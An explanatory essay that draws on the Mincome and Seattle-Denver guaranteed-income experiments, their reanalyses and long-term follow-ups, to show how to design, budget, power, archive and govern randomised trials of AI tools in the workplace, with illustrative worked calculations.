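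Researchers can check survey answers against records for a random subsample when recording everyone would be very expensive. Suppose a trial gives an AI tool to 1,000 employees, withholds it from another 1,000, and asks everyone how many hours a week they spend on paperwork. The researchers also use screen recordings or computer activity logs to measure the true hours of 100 people in each group.

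| | Control group | Treatment group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported hours, everyone | 10.0 | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| Reported hours, checked subsample | 10.0 | 7.0 | −3.0 |
| Measured hours, checked subsample | 10.5 | 8.5 | −2.0 |

The control group understates its hours by 0.5 a week and the treatment group by 1.5. Only the difference of one hour biases the result, so the corrected saving is two hours a week instead of three. If true hours have a standard deviation of 5 across people and reporting errors have a standard deviation of 3, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 hours, compared with about 0.7 hours using only the measured hours of the 200 people. The survey is therefore still useful despite its bias. The people in the subsample should not learn in advance which weeks the researchers will check, or they may report those weeks more carefully.

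Records can't measure loneliness or a sense of autonomy, but researchers can include a few survey questions that records can check, such as how many days of sick leave people took. If the treatment group understates its sick leave and the control group does not, the treatment group's answers about well-being deserve less confidence. Accurate answers about sick leave are only mildly reassuring, since people who report it honestly may still give polite answers about their feelings.

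Trust in an AI tool is easier to test because it affects what people do. Researchers can ask employees how much they trust the tool, then give them practice tasks in which some of its suggestions contain known mistakes. An employee who says they are cautious but accepts nine out of ten wrong suggestions trusts the tool more than they reported.

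## Archives, reanalysis and long follow-up

Researchers can check a trial's results later only if somebody has kept its records in a usable form. Most of Mincome's records stayed on paper for decades. In the meantime, economists relied on an estimate of Mincome's effect on work, and nobody can now reproduce that estimate.

### How Mincome ended

The Canadian and Manitoban governments gave Mincome a budget fixed in dollars during a period of high inflation. Under such a budget, rising costs can use up money meant for research. Suppose a trial has $10 million and plans to spend $2 million a year for four years on payments and interviews, leaving $2 million for analysis. If costs rise by 10 percent a year, the four years will cost $9.3 million, and the remaining $0.7 million will buy only about a quarter of the planned analysis at the higher prices.

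According to Riddell and Riddell, economic trouble and changes of government at both levels also shifted political priorities away from the experiment. Mincome closed in 1978 with no money for analysis, and nobody wrote a final report. The paper records later went to the national archives. In 1981 the federal government paid to restore some of the data, and by 1983 researchers could use a computer file covering part of the Winnipeg sample, though few were interested by then.

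The American trials left better records, but these also have gaps. *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, Munnell's overview of a 1986 conference, noted that the final reports on Gary and Seattle-Denver had never been made widely available. Riddell and Riddell could not match the number of Denver couples in the published studies to the public data, and found no document stating how many couples had started the trial.

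### The audit of the Winnipeg data

Until 2024 only one published study had used the Winnipeg surveys to estimate the effect on work. In 1991 the economists Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson reported that the payments had reduced men's work by 17 hours a year (1 percent) and women's by 15 hours (3 percent). Riddell and Riddell tried to reproduce these results but could not even reconstruct the sample, and Hum and Simpson's data and code are no longer available.

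| Winnipeg couples | Treatment group | Control group | Never enrolled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public data file | 325 | 181 | 195 |
| Hum and Simpson's sample | 302 | 348 | – |

Mincome's designers put more couples in the treatment group than in the control group, so a control group of 348 looks too large. Riddell and Riddell suspect that it included couples who had passed the first screening but never joined the experiment. This mistake is easy to make because the public file records missing hours as 0, although its manual gives −9 as the code for missing data, so couples who never enrolled appear to be out of work.

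This explanation fits the size of the control group but not the published result. In the reanalysis, control husbands averaged 493 hours of work in each survey period of about four months. Adding 167 husbands with zero hours to the 181 real ones would cut that average to 256, and treated husbands would then seem to work about 75 percent more than the control group. Hum and Simpson found almost no difference. They may have treated the zeros differently, and they also included single men without children. Nobody can settle the question without their code.

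Riddell and Riddell rebuilt the list of families from the paper files in Winnipeg. The public file contains 921 enrolled households of all types, and they found paper records for 913 of them. They also digitised the records of two groups of couples that the 1980s file had left out: 95 who had separated or whose household had changed in some other way, and 220 whom Mincome had recruited later to enlarge the sample. This raised the number of couples from 506 to 821, an increase of 62 percent (Riddell and Riddell say about 65).

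| Estimated fall in hours worked | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hum and Simpson | 3% | 1% |
| Reanalysis of the public file | 23% | 5% |
| Reanalysis with the recovered records | 26% | 8% |

For women, most of the correction came from the public file, which had been available to economists since the 1980s. The recovered records mattered more for men, because the fall in their hours became statistically significant only in the larger sample. Both estimates are imprecise, with margins of error that allow a fall of about 8 to 45 percent for women and 1 to 16 percent for men. Families reported their hours in interviews, so part of the measured fall may be work they did not report.

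Much of the Mincome data remains unusable. The survey answers from Dauphin and the other rural sites are still on paper. The *Data* page on Gregory Mason's website has a Winnipeg file with 1,408 variables on family life and attitudes, but Riddell and Riddell found large parts of it useless because nobody had written a codebook explaining what the numbers meant.

The new work needs checking too. One table in Riddell and Riddell's paper gives totals of 579 treated and 274 control couples, 853 in all, but the rows above them add up to 538 and 283, or 821 in all. They have promised to publish their data and code, which would let others check whether this is more than a typing error.

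### Did a guaranteed income break up marriages?

The most politically damaging finding came from the Seattle-Denver experiment. In 1977 and 1978 the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that the payments made couples more likely to separate. In their chapter of the official 1983 report, they estimated that the payments raised the break-up rate by 40 to 60 percent among white and black couples.

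In theory, a guaranteed income could either raise or lower the number of break-ups. Extra money may relieve a strained marriage, but it also makes it easier to leave, since each partner can claim payments after a split. Existing welfare mainly supported single mothers, so a plan that paid couples as well could have removed a reason to separate. Munnell reports that the least generous plans had the largest effect and the most generous had none, which is the opposite of what we would expect if easier exits explained the result.

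Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had earlier persuaded President Nixon to propose a guaranteed income, told the Senate in 1978 that the finding had made him question his support for the idea. Gilbert Steiner, who reviewed testimony from congressional hearings, concluded that the finding had convinced key politicians that any guaranteed income the country could afford would harm family stability.

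Glen Cain, an economist, reanalysed the data for the 1986 conference. He first reproduced the original results with the original model. He then dropped couples without children, separated families who received only payments from those who also received job training, and counted break-ups that happened after a couple had left the experiment. He also used all five years of the five-year plans, whereas the original researchers had emphasised the first three. With these changes, the effects became small and inconsistent.

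Tuma replied that Cain's own estimates for payments without training were still large, with increases of 17 percent for white couples and 31 percent for black couples. She argued that they lacked statistical significance because Cain had divided the sample into such small groups. Her objection is fair, but estimates from such small groups can't establish an effect or rule one out.

Riddell and Riddell took a simpler approach and analysed each city separately. The margins of error below follow from their published standard errors.

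| Site | Control couples who split up | Effect of the offer | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | 21.2% | +6.8 points | +1.7 to +11.9 |
| Denver | 27.4% | +1.5 points | −3.4 to +6.4 |
| Winnipeg | 24.6% | −1.6 points | −6.7 to +3.5 |

They conclude that the finding came entirely from Seattle, where treated husbands had been earning much less than control husbands before the payments began. Money troubles might have ended more of the treated couples' marriages even without the payments.

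The difference between Seattle and Denver is 5.3 points with a standard error of 3.6, so it could be due to chance. The combined results from Denver and Winnipeg are more persuasive. They show an effect of almost exactly zero, with a margin of about 3.5 points either way. A 40 percent rise in the rate of break-ups would have added about 8 points, so these results rule out the effect that alarmed Congress, though not a small one. The sociologist Lee Rainwater pointed out at the 1986 conference that even a real increase might not be bad if people were leaving destructive marriages.

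### The Seattle-Denver families after forty years

Price and Song (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, traced the Seattle-Denver families through government records, even though no surviving data set gave their names. The public data did include each person's date of birth, sex and family relationships. Price and Song used these as follows:

1. They took the pattern of birthdays in each family with at least two children. For example, very few mothers can have had sons on 1 February in 1960, 1961 and 1962.
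2. They searched Social Security files and Washington State birth records for the same pattern.
3. They moved all the birthdays by a set number of days and searched again. Any matches to these false birthdays had to be coincidences, which showed how often the method would pick the wrong family.
4. They kept people whom they could match to a single Social Security number with at least 95 percent confidence.

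The matching identified 45 percent of the parents and 59 percent of the children. Price and Song estimate that about 5 percent of the matched parents are the wrong people. Treated and control parents were equally likely to be found, so the missing families do not necessarily bias the comparison. The earnings records cover 1978 to 2013, and the amounts below are in 2013 dollars.

| Outcome for parents | Average | Effect of the offer |
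| --- | --- | --- |
| Had earnings in a given year, up to age 60 | 70.9% | −3.3 points |
| Yearly earnings, up to age 60 | $23,748 | −$1,761 |
| Ever applied for disability benefits | 31.8% | +6.3 points |
| Ever received disability benefits | 24.7% | +2.2 points (not significant) |
| Had died by 2013 | 38.5% | +1.4 points (not significant) |

Price and Song found no significant effect on the children in any of the main outcomes. They could rule out a change of more than $1,500 a year in the children's adult earnings.

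The loss in parents' earnings was slow to appear. Families on three-year plans earned about as much as the control group in the two years after their payments stopped, so a study that ended then would have missed the effect. The loss was greatest when the parents were in their fifties.

In their 2017 draft, Price and Song suggest that treated parents retired earlier, perhaps because they had saved some of the money. Savings alone seem too small to explain the effect, because each extra dollar of benefits was associated with about three dollars less in lifetime earnings. Their 2018 version instead suggests that changes of occupation may have caused it. Price and Song's *Online Appendix for "The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance"* (2025) offers some support. After the payments ended, people from the three-year plans held jobs that involved more repetitive work and needed slightly less reasoning,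 mathematics and language. However, the appendix tests dozens of job characteristics, so a few differences would arise by chance. The appendix offers little sign that recipients had come to value work less. Treated men were slightly more likely than control men to agree that a man without a full-time job loses his family's respect.

The size of the loss is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about $160 to $3,360 a year. Seattle's unbalanced groups do not seem to explain the loss, because the estimate for Denver alone is almost the same, at $1,765. But the Denver sample is smaller, and its result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

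The appendix also reports no significant long-run effect on whether Seattle couples split up. This adds little to the marriage dispute, since the margin of error is almost 9 points either way and the measure does not separate legal divorce from the end of cohabitation.

### How the results reached the public

Widerquist argues that public debate reduced dozens of technical reports to two claims: that a guaranteed income made people work less and that it broke up marriages. Few people outside the research world discussed how small the reduction in work was, although most of the researchers thought that was the main result.

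Supporters of a guaranteed income also simplified the results. In 1970, while Congress was considering Nixon's plan, federal officials released early figures from New Jersey which suggested that work had not fallen and might even have risen. Munnell reports that advocates kept citing these figures after later results contradicted them. More recently, an article in Vice called Mincome "a staggering success" based on the 1 and 3 percent figures that Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce.

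The follow-up study was misreported too. An article from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education reported that the payments had cut the probability of working by 3.3 percent. The study found a drop of 3.3 percentage points, or 4.6 percent of the average. The article also presented the study as evidence about cash without work requirements in general, but the families had lost 50 to 80 cents of their payment for each dollar they earned, at least at first.

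Some of those involved thought the experiments had nevertheless informed policy well. The economist Robert Reischauer said at the 1986 conference that officials and members of Congress who favoured welfare reform had often discussed the findings in their meetings, and that the findings had shaped President Carter's reform plan in many ways. Watts argued that the trials had greatly narrowed the range of estimates of how people respond to wages and benefits. Munnell observed that most people at the conference seemed to agree, but that many of them had helped design or run the experiments.

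Reischauer thought voters already believed that welfare cost too much and supported people who could work, and that trials designed to measure how much less people worked were bound to strengthen that belief. He did not blame bad reporting for the failure of reform. A clearer summary would not have solved this problem, though it might have prevented some errors. For an AI trial, the headline result should at least name the model, the date and the kind of worker. "Early-2025 AI tools slowed 16 experienced developers by 19 percent" is harder to misuse than "AI slowed developers by 19 percent."

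### What an AI trial should keep

The money for analysis should be set aside where the trial's managers cannot spend it before the first participant gets the tool. Otherwise, managers who run short will be tempted to spend it on licences, especially if staff use the tool more than expected and the provider charges by use. A funder could place the money with a university and require a public report by a fixed date, whatever the result.

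The consent participants give at enrolment should cover the use of their tax, employment and education records for decades afterwards. A statistics office can hold the names and identity numbers separately from the survey answers. Price and Song had no such list, and matching only 45 percent of participants makes standard errors about 50 percent larger than matching all of them would. They also had to leave out every family with fewer than two children.

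An AI trial produces one kind of record that the income experiments did not need. A reader today can work out what Mincome would have paid any family, because the formula fits on one line. But when a provider withdraws an AI model, nobody outside the company can see how it would have answered a new question. Researchers should therefore save the following as the trial goes along:

- the exact model version and the dates when it changed
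- the provider's and employer's standing instructions to the model, and its settings
- participants' prompts, the model's answers, and any files or search results it used
- a daily record of who had access
- a codebook, written while the people who collected the data still work on the trial

The codebook should distinguish between the reasons for a zero. An employee with no recorded prompts may have ignored the tool, lost access to it, left the company or never joined the trial. Suppose 100 employees are on the list, 20 of them have left, and the other 80 send an average of 60 prompts a month. A researcher who counts the 20 who left as non-users will report an average of 48.

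Before a model is withdrawn, researchers can give it and its replacement the same few hundred tasks and keep both sets of answers. Later readers could then judge how far the old results might apply to the new model. Researchers could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, for part of the trial. This would make the trial easier to repeat, though it wouldn't necessarily preserve the search tools, filters and other software used with the model. The open-weight model may also be weaker than the best commercial models, which would make the results less relevant to what most employers buy.

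Saving an AI tool's answers is often more useful than saving a copy of the model. If researchers in 2036 want to know whether a law firm's trainees accepted bad advice from an AI tool in 2026, they can find the advice the trainees received in the logs. Running the old model again might produce different advice, because most models generate text partly at random.

### Who can see the data

METR has published data from its developer trials, so TFD, who had not worked on the late-2025 trial, could examine how much the developers' refusal to submit some tasks might have distorted its result. Other research teams release data only on request, which works only while someone still has the files and answers requests. When a company tests a tool on its own staff or suppliers, as Alibaba and Google did, outsiders usually need its permission to see the raw records.

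Privacy is a good reason to restrict access. Price and Song identified people in a public file that contained no names. Developers who work on open-source projects are particularly easy to identify because the time and author of each code change are public. Prompts can reveal even more, such as a patient's symptoms, a client's legal problem or a complaint about a manager.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold data. Prompts may describe products they have not yet announced, and competitors could learn from detailed logs where a tool fails. These concerns are often legitimate, but a company can also use them as an excuse to withhold data that cast doubt on a favourable result. Researchers should therefore agree the terms of access before anyone knows the result.

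Price and Song's work also shows how outsiders can study data they aren't allowed to see. Authorised Social Security staff handled the individual records on the agency's secure computers. An AI trial could let outside researchers send their code to a university or statistics office, which would run it on the full logs and return only tables covering groups large enough to hide individuals. This is slower than downloading a file, and the researchers can't look through the data for unexpected patterns.

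Researchers can publish the analysis code, the codebook and the number of people enrolled, treated, lost and analysed in each group for almost every trial. These counts reveal no personal or commercial secrets, and the count of 348 control couples is one of the main reasons to doubt the accepted Mincome result.

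## Planning an AI trial on a fixed budget: a worked example

Few funders can afford every remedy for the flaws of the income experiments. Paying to enroll whole towns, add treatment groups, conduct interviews or follow participants for longer leaves less money for the other remedies. Planners can compare these options by calculating the smallest effect each version of the trial could detect.

### Too many plans for too few families

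The American income experiments had a large budget but spread it over many small groups. *The Role of Randomized Field Trials in Social Science Research* (Moffitt, 2003) puts their cost at more than $100 million in early-1970s dollars and counts 48 groups in Seattle-Denver. That experiment had 4,800 families, an average of 100 per group. By the method explained below, a comparison of two groups that size would probably miss any difference in employment smaller than about 16 percentage points.

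Hausman and Wise advised future experimenters to estimate the effect of one treatment precisely, and to add another only if they could estimate its effect precisely too. They thought it was far more important to learn whether a plan cuts work by 2 percent or 16 percent than whether a similar plan would cut it by 16 percent or 17.

Moffitt also thinks there were too many groups, but is more sympathetic to the aim. Because the plans varied in their guarantees and reduction rates, analysts could fit a line through all the results and predict the effect of a plan nobody had tried. That works because guarantees and rates are numbers. AI assistants, training courses and office rules have no common scale, so results for five of them are a poor guide to a sixth. Hausman and Wise's advice therefore suits AI trials better.

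### The smallest effect a trial can detect

Suppose a foundation wants to know how an AI assistant for office work affects employment. The sample sizes, prices and percentages in this example are illustrative. Researchers recruit 6,000 people who do office work or are looking for it, and offer the assistant to a randomly chosen half. Two years later they check who has a job. They expect about 80 percent of the control group to have one.

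Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, proposed judging a design by the smallest true effect that it has a good chance of detecting. By convention, a good chance is 80 percent, and detecting an effect means finding a result that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The formula is then:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error

An estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so for 80 percent of them to be significant, the true effect must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from zero.

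When researchers assign individuals,

standard error = σ × √[1 / (P(1 − P)N)]

Here N is the number of workers, P is the share offered the assistant, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome that is true of 80 percent of workers, σ is 0.4. The standard error is 0.4 × √[1 / (0.5 × 0.5 × 6,000)], or 1.03 percentage points, so the trial can detect an effect of 2.9 points or more.

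Now suppose the researchers assign whole towns, to capture effects on other workers. They choose 60 towns with 100 office workers each and give the assistant to everyone in half of them. The design effect measures how much information is lost because people in one town share employers and local slumps:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of workers per town, and ρ (rho) is the share of the outcome's variation that lies between towns. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of that, about 2.44, and the smallest detectable effect rises to 7.1 points. The 6,000 workers give about as much precision as 1,000 individually assigned workers would.

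Many past trials were no more precise than that. Greenberg and Barnow (2013) report in *Flawed Social Experiments* that half of 143 social experiments completed between 1962 and 1996 had fewer than 1,000 participants.

The result depends heavily on ρ. *The Core Analytics of Randomized Experiments for Social Research* (Bloom 2006) gives a usual range of 0.01 to 0.20. The smallest effect the town trial could detect is 4.1 points if ρ is 0.01 and 13.2 points if it is 0.20. In this example, a ρ of 0.05 means that town employment rates have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Planners can check that figure against a census before they commit any money.

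Ignoring the towns in the analysis does not solve the problem. Bloom quotes the statistician Jerome Cornfield, who called this kind of analysis "an exercise in self-deception." If the researchers treated the 6,000 workers as independent, an assistant with no effect would produce a statistically significant result about 42 percent of the time.

### How large an effect to expect

Planners have little direct evidence on how AI tools affect people's chances of having a job, so they must use estimates from other programmes. The French job-placement scheme had a direct effect of 2.5 percentage points on long-term employment and a spillover of about −2.1 points. The average effect in the four largest recent cash pilots was −3.2 points. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income In The Wild*, reviewed a slightly different set of four American cash pilots and concluded that on average they had no appreciable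 effect on work. The smallest of Landry's four had about 346 recipients who answered surveys. With a control group of the same size, it could detect only employment effects of about 8.5 points or more.

*The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* discusses the sociologist Peter Rossi's more pessimistic aphorism that the expected measured effect of any large social programme is zero. That is too strong as a forecast, but it is a useful check on a funder's optimism. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research network that runs field trials, also warns that published studies tend to overstate effects.

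An effect of 2 or 3 points in either direction is therefore a reasonable planning assumption. The trial of individuals could barely detect it, and the town trial probably could not. If the true effect were 3 points, the town trial would have a 22 percent chance of a significant result. Any significant result would have to be at least 4.9 points, so it would exaggerate the effect by more than half.

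AI use outside the trial makes effects harder still to detect. If the groups differ in AI use by only 50 percentage points, the trial of individuals can detect effects on users no smaller than about 5.8 points (2.9/0.5). J-PAL notes that halving the gap in use quadruples the sample a trial needs.

### Dropout, a second licence and more towns

The table recalculates the smallest detectable effect, in percentage points, for several changes to the plan.

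| Illustrative design | Assigning individuals | Assigning towns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,000 workers, in 60 towns of 100 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, with 30 percent of outcomes missing | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| The same, split equally between no licence, a one-year licence and a five-year licence | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| 12,000 workers, in 60 towns of 200 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 12,000 workers, in 120 towns of 100 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
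| 6,000 workers, in 120 towns of 50 | 2.9 | 5.4 |

Dropout hardly affects the precision of the town trial, because 70 workers give almost as precise an estimate for a town as 100 do. But it can bias both trials equally badly. With 30 percent missing from each group, the worst-case bounds are 60 points apart however the researchers assigned people. Money spent on finding missing participants mainly reduces bias, which this formula doesn't measure.

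Adding a second licence length costs more than the table suggests, because its purpose is to compare the two licences, and the difference between them is probably smaller than the effect of either. If a five-year licence changed employment by 4 points and a one-year licence by 2, the researchers would need about 6,300 workers in each group to detect the 2-point difference.

Adding towns helps much more than adding workers in the same towns. Another 6,000 workers in the original 60 towns would lower the smallest detectable effect from 7.1 to 6.8 points, and no number of extra workers in those towns could lower it below 6.5. Recruiting the same 6,000 workers from 60 new towns would lower it to 5.0.

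Records from before the trial may be better value than either. Bloom points out that past outcomes are usually the best predictors of future ones. If past employment rates explained three-quarters of the variation between towns, adjusting for them would cut the smallest detectable effect of the original town trial from 7.1 to 4.3 points with the same number of workers.

Researchers who test ten unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to test each outcome at 0.5 percent, which raises the smallest detectable effect from 2.9 to 3.8 points for individuals and from 7.1 to 9.2 points for towns.

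### Three plans for $5 million

Suppose the foundation has $5 million and sets aside $500,000 for analysis and archiving. Recruiting a worker and linking them to payroll records costs $100. The assistant, with training and support, costs $1,000 per user for two years. Interviews cost $150 per worker, and organising a town costs $15,000. The original trial of 6,000 individuals, with interviews for everyone, would use the whole budget.

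Without the interviews, the foundation has another $900,000 to spend. An extra worker costs $1,100 in the treatment group but only $100 in the control group. J-PAL gives a rule for this situation:

treated workers / control workers = √(cost of a control worker / cost of a treated worker)

Here the ratio of treated to control workers is √(100/1,100), or about 0.3, so the trial needs 3.3 control workers for each treated one. Spending all $900,000 on control workers gives four for each treated one, which is almost as good. The smallest detectable effect falls to 2.3 points. The same rule applies to towns, where a control town costs $25,000 and a fully treated one $125,000.

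Each plan below costs $4.5 million before analysis and uses payroll records alone.

| Illustrative plan | Participants | Smallest detectable effect | Question it answers | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 3,000 workers with the assistant, 12,000 without | 2.3 points | Does the assistant change a user's own chances of having a job? | Effects on other workers |
| Whole towns | 25 towns where every office worker has it, 55 where none does | 6.6 points | What happens to employment when every office worker has it? | Small effects, and any split between users' gains and others' losses |
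| Mixed | 45 towns where a random half of office workers have it, 45 where none does | 3.3 points for users compared with neighbours; 6.0 for the spillover on neighbours | Do users gain at their neighbours' expense? | The effect of giving it to everyone |

A software buyer or a job seeker would learn most from the first plan. A government would want the second or third, but neither is precise enough to detect the effects that are likely. Adjusting for past employment, as described above, would lower the smallest detectable effect to 4.0 points in the whole-town plan and the smallest detectable spillover to 3.9 points in the mixed plan. A spillover as large as the one in France would probably still go undetected. To detect a spillover of 2 points, the mixed plan would need about 335 towns and $17 million, so a funder with $5 million should not promise to settle the question of displacement.

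The foundation can still afford some interviews. In the first plan, interviewing 1,000 people costs $150,000, the same as 1,500 control workers, and giving up those workers leaves the smallest detectable effect at 2.3 points. A sample of 1,000 is too small to detect modest changes in well-being but large enough to show how people use the assistant and whether they use other assistants. In the whole-town plan, paying for the interviews would mean giving up six control towns, and precision there is already poor.

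### Which questions suit a trial

The welfare trials that followed the income experiments were cheaper and simpler. According to Moffitt, most of those in the 1980s cost between $1 million and $3 million. They tested one or two changes to the existing welfare programme and took their main outcomes from administrative records. They avoided the income experiments' problems with attrition and underreporting, and strongly influenced the welfare law that Congress passed in 1988.

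Randomised trials were less useful in the 1990s, when states tried to change the whole culture of welfare. Many states moved almost everyone to new rules and kept a small control group on the old ones. Some control families wrongly believed that the new rules applied to them, and all of them lived among people whose attitudes to work were changing. Moffitt concludes that randomised trials suit incremental reforms within a stable system, and that researchers need other methods to study a reform of the system itself.

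AI at work resembles the 1990s more than the 1980s. Control workers in the foundation's trial would live in an economy that AI is already changing, and their employers may hire fewer people because of tools outside the trial. The first plan can measure what one assistant adds in those conditions, but not what AI as a whole has done to office work.

Moffitt also describes entry effects, which occur when a reform changes who joins a programme. The early welfare trials randomised people who were already on welfare or applying for it, so they missed anyone whom the reform discouraged from applying. The foundation's trial would likewise miss a school leaver who hears about AI and decides not to train for office work. Payroll records for whole towns could show whether fewer newcomers were joining the occupation, if the researchers counted everyone working in it and not just the people on their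 original list. But school leavers read national news, so those in the control towns may be put off as well.

Another limitation is that the treatment, "an AI assistant with training and support", is too loosely defined for anyone to repeat. Moffitt calls this a "black box". Welfare-to-work programmes had the same problem because they left many decisions to caseworkers, and some impressive results did not recur elsewhere. Researchers should record what each office did with the tool, including who was allowed to use it, for which tasks, and what managers did with the time it saved.

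### Flaws that a larger sample cannot fix

*Flaws in Evaluations of Social Programs* (Greenberg and Barnow, 2014) sorts recurrent flaws into four kinds: imprecise estimates, biased estimates, a treatment that differs from the planned one, and a design that the researchers had to weaken. A larger sample helps only with imprecision.

Their 2013 paper gives many examples of treatments that went wrong. A negative income tax trial in Germany produced no conclusions about the tax's effects at six of its seven sites, partly because most sites explained a complicated scheme only by letter. In an Illinois trial of help with education costs, fewer than 9 percent of the treatment group took part, and the organisers had done little beyond sending a letter. If only 9 percent of workers used the foundation's assistant, the original trial of 6,000 could detect an effect on users only if it was at least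 32 points. Spending a few hundred thousand dollars on training and help desks could therefore improve the trial more than spending the same sum on extra participants.

Staff can also undermine random assignment. In a New Orleans project for homeless drug users, staff put only people they considered motivated on the list for treatment, and fewer than a third of those treated were assigned at random. An office manager might try to get the AI assistant for a favourite employee. A computer outside the company should make the draw, and the researchers should keep the list.

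### Withholding the assistant

Some experiments failed at the planning stage because people objected to the control group. Greenberg and Barnow report that the British government dropped a planned randomised trial of an employment programme for disabled people, largely because of concern about denying the control group services, although nobody knew whether the programme worked. In 2005, the US Department of Labor designed a trial of a programme for young offenders, but none of the six programme sites would accept random assignment.

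The case for a lottery is strongest when there is not enough of something for everyone. The foundation can afford about 3,000 licences, so most office workers will go without one however the foundation allocates them, and a draw is fairer than letting managers choose. The case is weaker if good evidence already shows that a tool prevents serious harm, such as medication errors, or if the trial takes away something people already have. Control workers should therefore keep whatever AI they already use, as recommended earlier for long workplace trials.

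The treatment group needs protection too, since its members might lose their jobs because of the assistant. A worker whose employer proposes the trial may find it hard to refuse, so someone outside the company should ask for consent, and the employer should not learn who said no. Consent is harder to get in a town trial, because a job seeker who never joined may lose a vacancy to someone with the assistant, and researchers cannot ask everyone in town for permission. They can seek the agreement of elected local officials and publish the plan beforehand, but neither is the same as individual consent.

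Politicians may press for a smaller control group. Bloom shows that this reduces precision only slightly at first. If 80 percent of the original 6,000 workers got the assistant, the smallest detectable effect would rise from 2.9 to 3.6 points, and at 90 percent it would be 4.8. But the extra licences would be expensive. J-PAL suggests instead letting everyone use the tool and encouraging a random half to do so. Nobody would be denied the tool, but if encouragement raised use by only 20 percentage points, the smallest detectable effect on the people it persuaded would be about 14.5 points.

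The cheapest plan has the opposite problem, because a volunteer would have only a one-in-five chance of getting the assistant. The researchers should be open about those odds and what the assistant offers. Recruiters for a British trial at first did not tell single mothers about its cash bonuses, to avoid disappointing those who ended up in the control group, and very few volunteered.

### Who may stop the trial

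Participants should be free to leave at any time. An employer should be able to withdraw the assistant from its offices, for example after a data leak, but its contract should let the researchers keep using payroll records to follow everyone already assigned. Otherwise, the employers with the worst experiences would disappear from the results.

Only an independent board should be able to stop the whole trial because of its results. The foundation, the employers and the company selling the assistant all have an interest in the outcome, so none should see interim comparisons between the groups. A funder can still stop paying, however. An Israeli trial of cash awards for school pupils ended after one year of a planned three, following critical press coverage. A written agreement to fund the full period makes that harder.

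The board also needs a rule for reading early results. If it tests the data at five evenly spaced dates and stops as soon as a result is significant at the 5 percent level, it will declare an assistant that has no effect helpful or harmful about 14 percent of the time. A simple safeguard is to act on an early difference only if it exceeds three standard errors, or about 2.4 percentage points of employment in the first plan.

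Early time savings should not be a reason to stop the trial and give everyone the assistant. The trial is meant to find out what happens to jobs, and employers may take a year or more to change their staffing. But the board should act on a serious privacy breach without waiting for a significant fall in employment.

### What to fix in advance

The evaluation plan that the Minneapolis Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank, produced for the city's basic income pilot covers much of what an AI trial needs. It includes checks on random assignment and dropout, power calculations, and separate corrections for multiple tests in the main and exploratory analyses. The foundation's researchers should publish a similar plan before the draw, stating:

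- the main outcome and its date, here having a job two years after assignment
- which groups they will compare, and how they will allow for towns
- the assumed values of σ, ρ, dropout and AI use in each group
- how they will treat missing records and people who move away
- the few other outcomes and subgroups they will test, with the correction for multiple tests
- the stopping rule, and the names of the people who will apply it

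They should also state how large an effect would matter to the foundation. Landry quotes three headlines about one cash study: one reported that the money left poor people worse off, another that it had proved its worth, and a third that the evidence was still incomplete. With a published threshold, people could still disagree about values, but it would be harder to choose a standard of success after seeing the result.

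The threshold matters most when a result is not significant. J-PAL warns that people may use such a result from an underpowered trial to end a programme that works. Suppose the foundation had decided that a loss of 2 points would be serious, and the first plan then found a gain of 0.5 points, with a margin of error from −1.1 to +2.1. The researchers could rule out a serious loss of jobs among users. If the whole-town plan produced the same estimate, its margin would run from about −4 to +5 points, so they could not rule out a serious loss or a substantial gain.
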